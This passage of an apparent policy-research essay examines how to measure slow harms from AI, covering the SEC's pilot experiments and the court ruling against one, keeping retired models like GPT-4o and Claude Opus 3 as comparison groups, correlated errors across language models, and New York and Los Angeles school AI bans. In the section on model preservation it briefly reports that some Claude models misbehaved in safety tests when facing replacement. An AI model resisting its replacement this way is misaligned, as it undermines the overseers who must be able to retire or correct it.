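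The exchanges sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court struck down the pilot in *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC*. The SEC had relied on its general power to make rules that carry out the securities laws. But it had not proposed a permanent rule on fees and rebates or decided that one was needed, and it wanted the data to make that decision. The court held that the general power did not allow the SEC to impose large and unequal costs on exchanges merely to find out whether there was a problem worth regulating.

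The short-selling pilot had a stronger legal basis by this reasoning. In October 2003, the SEC proposed both the pilot and a permanent rule that would have applied one uniform test to all the stocks. It then postponed its decision on the permanent rule until it had the pilot's results. The pilot also lifted a restriction, whereas the fee pilot would have imposed new ones.

The ruling is a serious obstacle to studying slow harm from AI. An agency would order a holdout group mainly because nobody knows whether a system is harming people. If it must first identify the harm and propose a remedy, it may be unable to get the evidence it needs to do either. The court was interpreting securities law, so other agencies' authority would depend on their own statutes, but any agency with only a general rulemaking power could face the same challenge.

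A legislature could avoid this result by writing the power to experiment into law. The statute would need to say that the agency may order a randomized comparison to find out whether a harm exists, before proposing a permanent rule. It would also need to let the agency treat similar companies or users differently, since random assignment does that. Limits on the length, size and cost of each experiment, and rules for ending it early, would make the power easier to defend.

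A statute that mentions an experiment does not necessarily let a regulator make companies take part in one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, only required the SEC to study and report on the feasibility, benefits and costs of a voluntary pilot on reporting short sales, according to the SEC's *Short Sale Position and Transaction Reporting* (2014).

*Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, by Perault and Brennen, offers model state laws with more detailed limits. Under its bill on online violence, a company could test a product for 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more. The company would have to tell consumers that they were using a test product and when the test was expected to end. An 11-member committee would report on the effects each year, and the programme would expire after four years. But companies would apply to join in return for relief from certain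 laws, so a company that suspected its product was harmful could stay out. The Minnesota and Illinois bills avoided this problem by making a holdout compulsory in the statute itself.

### From stocks to people

The SEC chose the stocks for its short-selling pilot by a simple published rule, so outsiders could check that it had not picked favourable cases. At least four other research teams studied the pilot at the same time as SEC staff. Both practices would suit a trial of an AI system, but the developer would hold most of the data, so the law would have to give independent researchers access to it.

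People are much harder to study than the stocks in an SEC trial. They can refuse to take part, leave halfway through, get the treatment from another supplier, or remember the old rule after it has been lifted. An AI trial would therefore face the refusals, losses and carry-over that affected the experiments at METR and X. Exchanges also record every trade automatically, whereas researchers who want to know about sleep or loneliness have to ask people.

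The SEC's pilot also affected trading quickly. Short sellers began to treat the two groups of stocks differently one day before the pilot started, because they knew the date and could profit by acting early. Twenty trading days were enough to measure the change. An AI system's effect on people's skills or relationships could take years to appear, so the SEC's experience doesn't show how long an AI trial should last.

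An AI developer would also have more influence over the result. No single trader could decide the outcome of the short-selling pilot, but a developer runs the system under test and needs a good result to get approval. It could give trial users extra support or fix their problems faster than it would after full release. A regulator would need to check that trial users received the same service the public would get later.

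## Keeping different models and places without AI

When neither a company nor a regulator has set up a random holdout, researchers need another comparison group. They could compare users of different AI models, if several models remain in use, or compare AI users with a population without AI, such as pupils in a school district that bans it. Companies keep some old models available, and the two largest American school districts restricted AI in September 2026, but nobody assigned people to these groups at random.

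### Stored models and the people who used them

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its replies. A company that stores a retired model's weights can run the model again on old prompts and check, for instance, whether it flattered people more than its successor does. But if the company moved all its users to the successor in 2025, running the old model in 2028 will not show how those people would have slept or worked had they stayed on the old model.

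Researchers can use a model's stored weights to run a new experiment later. In 2028, for example, they could randomly assign volunteers to the 2025 model or the current one. The comparison would be sound for those volunteers, but many would already have used newer chatbots for years. That experience could hide the effect the old model had on people who had never used a chatbot.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists four problems with retiring models. Some Claude models misbehaved in safety tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model. Researchers still have much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with modern ones. The fourth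 problem, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Of the reasons for keeping old models, only research has much to do with measurement, and that research compares models, not the people who use them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* mentions the loss to "ongoing and comparative studies" and a hope of making past models public again, but gives no date for this and no plan to keep a group of users on an old model.

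Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to others on request through its API, a connection that lets outside software send prompts to a model. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept this model available partly because many users and researchers loved it. Everyone who uses it has chosen to, so they are not a valid holdout group.

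API access is still useful because outside researchers can build their own chat application and randomly assign volunteers to an old or a new model. But the old model has to remain available until the study ends. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A year-long study using the model would have had two months' warning. A company could support such research by agreeing to keep a model available to registered studies until they finish.

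### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but paying customers asked for it back and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours of the removal, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model came back only for paying subscribers.

OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because newer versions had improved in these respects and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not mention measurement as a reason for either decision.

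For six months, some ChatGPT users had GPT-4o while most had newer models. The group was probably large enough to study. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it included about 800,000 people, nearly as many as the million-person holdout in the first section.

But these people had paid for ChatGPT, noticed the change of model and chosen to go back to GPT-4o. If they turned out lonelier than people on newer models, their loneliness could be the reason they went back rather than a result of using GPT-4o.

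OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations with a lottery among the people who asked for GPT-4o back, giving it to half of them immediately and to the rest three months later. Both groups would have wanted the model equally. The result would have applied only to people like them, but they are the people whose attachment to the chatbot causes the most concern. Some of the difference between the groups could have come from disappointment among those who had to wait, so OpenAI would have needed to ask about that.

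Random dates would also have helped at the final retirement, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from everyone on the same day. Some people may have kept using it through the API, where it remained available. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were making substitutes.

### When two models share a flaw

Even with random assignment, a comparison between two models reveals a harm only if the models differ in whatever causes it. Let *s* be the part of the effect that models A and B have in common, relative to using no AI, and let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the parts specific to each. The measured difference is

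$$(s + u_A) - (s + u_B) = u_A - u_B$$

The shared part cancels, however many people take part.

Suppose chatbot A is too quick to reassure people about medical symptoms, and another company trains chatbot B partly on A's replies, so B learns the same habit. Each year, 10 in 1,000 people without a chatbot delay seeing a doctor about something serious. With either chatbot, 12 in 1,000 do. A researcher who randomly assigns two million people to A or B will find about the same rate in both groups. If each chatbot has 100 million users, the two together cause 400,000 additional delays a year that this comparison cannot detect.

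Flaws can spread this way because developers train models on other models' outputs. Some do it deliberately because a stronger model's answers are useful training data, while others do it unintentionally by collecting web pages that contain machine-written text. Companies can also produce the same flaw independently if they all reward replies that users rate highly, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update.

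#### How alike language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. Two good models will usually agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer expected by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
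|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A researcher who randomly assigned people to one of these two models might in effect be comparing a model with itself.

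Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error, and this happens more often with accurate models. Forecasts avoid that problem because later events settle the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

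Shared errors also make it harder to learn from stored models. Researchers who replay thousands of old conversations may use another model to grade the replies, and that model may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Using several judges may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

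Some harm appears only when many organisations use similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been less qualified. A comparison between firms with different models could not reveal the problem, because every firm still interviews a quarter of its applicants.

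These studies measured errors on tests and in ratings, not effects on users. Two models that fail the same exam questions could still differ in how much they flatter people. Researchers should therefore check whether the models differ in the suspected behaviour before starting a long trial. To measure a harm that all chatbots cause, they need a comparison group of people who don't use chatbots.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

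On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year ban on generative AI for pupils from preschool to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The ban has exceptions for some pupils, including those who need assistive technology, and teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in trials of five AI tools.

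The same day, officials in Los Angeles disclosed a moratorium for students of all ages. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, puts the number of students at about 378,000. The moratorium covers only district-owned devices and exempts teachers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026). Administrators had imposed it without telling the school board, so outside researchers had little chance to collect data beforehand.

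The bans allow several comparisons, each with a different weakness:

| Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Younger New York pupils before and after the ban | The city limited screen time at the same time |
| New York's eighth and ninth grades | Pupils differ in age, and most ninth-graders also have little AI at school |
| New York City and other districts in the state | The city differs from them in many other ways |
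| High schools with and without AI trials | Schools apply to take part |
| Los Angeles and other Californian districts | Los Angeles also limited screens and stopped sending computers home every day |

The comparison with other districts in New York State is probably the most useful, because those districts set their own AI policies. But it requires the parallel-trends assumption, and New York City is a single district, so a teachers' strike or a new reading programme there could distort the result. The comparison may also not last, because legislators are considering a policy for the whole state, according to WXXI News' *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2026).

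Researchers could also compare schools within the city. A school that used AI heavily last year lost more AI use than one that hardly used it, so if the tools were harming pupils, results should improve most at the first school. Both schools would share the city's other policies, but heavy users might differ in other ways, and the city would need records of how much each school had used AI.

#### Separating AI from other changes

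In both cities, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of removing AI and reducing screen time.

In Los Angeles, researchers could briefly separate the effects of the school district's AI moratorium from those of its screen limits. The moratorium covered every grade in the autumn, but the screen limits were due to reach all grades only by January, according to KTVU's *L.A. Unified bans screens for youngest students*. Older students therefore lost access to AI on school devices several months before the full screen limits applied to them. That may be long enough to see a change in how they do their homework, but probably not in their skills.

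It is also unclear what New York's ban removed. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), an adviser explained that schools would switch off a product's AI features where possible and otherwise stop using the product. One pupil might therefore lose only the AI tutor inside a reading program while another loses the whole program. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reports that some companies dispute whether their products belong on the city's list of 38 barred products. Researchers would need to record what each school stopped using and what replaced it.

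#### AI use at home

Most American teenagers use AI for schoolwork whether or not their schools allow it, according to two national surveys cited in Education Week's *We Need Research on AI in Schools* (2026). Suppose students without a ban use AI for one hour a week at school and two hours at home, and that the effect is proportional to the time spent. A school ban then removes a third of their use, so the difference between students with and without a ban is a third of the full effect. Detecting it takes nine times as many students as it would if the ban ended all use. If students replace half of the lost hour with extra use at home, the difference falls to a sixth of the full effect, and detecting it takes 36 times as many.

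The bans therefore provide better evidence about whether schools should supply AI than about whether AI harms children. Home use probably matters less for six-year-olds, who are less likely to have their own devices. It may also matter less for Los Angeles students whose only computer comes from the district. But those students may be poorer than their classmates, so findings about them may not apply to everyone.

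#### Random schools and start dates

New York's high school trials could provide a randomized comparison at little extra cost. According to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, any high school can apply, and the city reviews each application individually. If too many suitable schools applied, the city could choose among them by lottery and use the rest as a comparison group.

Suppose 200 schools applied, the city chose 100, and researchers tested 100 students in each of the 200. With a correlation of 0.15 between students at the same school, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.16 standard deviations. That may be too large to be useful, since students will use one of the tools, Quill, for only 15 minutes a week. Adjusting for earlier test scores would improve precision.

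The city could run a larger trial if it ends the ban for younger pupils. If 900 schools teach them, the city could randomly choose 300 to bring AI back in September 2027, 300 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. On the same assumptions, researchers could detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations after one year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. After two years, they could compare the first 300 schools with the last 300 and detect an effect of about 0.09.

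If all the schools followed the same screen-time rules, the comparison would isolate the effect of school AI. Children who started school during the ban would also show little lingering effect from earlier classroom use. AI use at home would still limit what the trial could show about AI as a whole.

Randomizing whole districts might reveal effects that spread between schools, but it would be harder. A state education official told legislators that New York's constitution leaves decisions about AI products to individual districts, according to WXXI News. The state might therefore have to ask districts to volunteer for a lottery.

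Making schools wait is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the tools help. Education Week reports that a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools found only 20 with strong causal evidence. The Alliance for Learning Innovation, a coalition of researchers, funders and companies, wants the federal government to pay for research across states and districts, which could include trials of this kind.

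New York has promised to study its policy, but it is still developing what Samuels describes as a "limited evaluation plan" for the high school trials. Campaigners who support the ban have complained that the city lacks measures for evaluating the tools, according to Mills Rodrigo. A coalition of educators, parents, students and others will recommend future policy in April 2027, before the school year ends and only about five months after the high school trials were due to start.

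The bans could also lose political support before any slow effect becomes visible. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were moving towards allowing it within about eight months.
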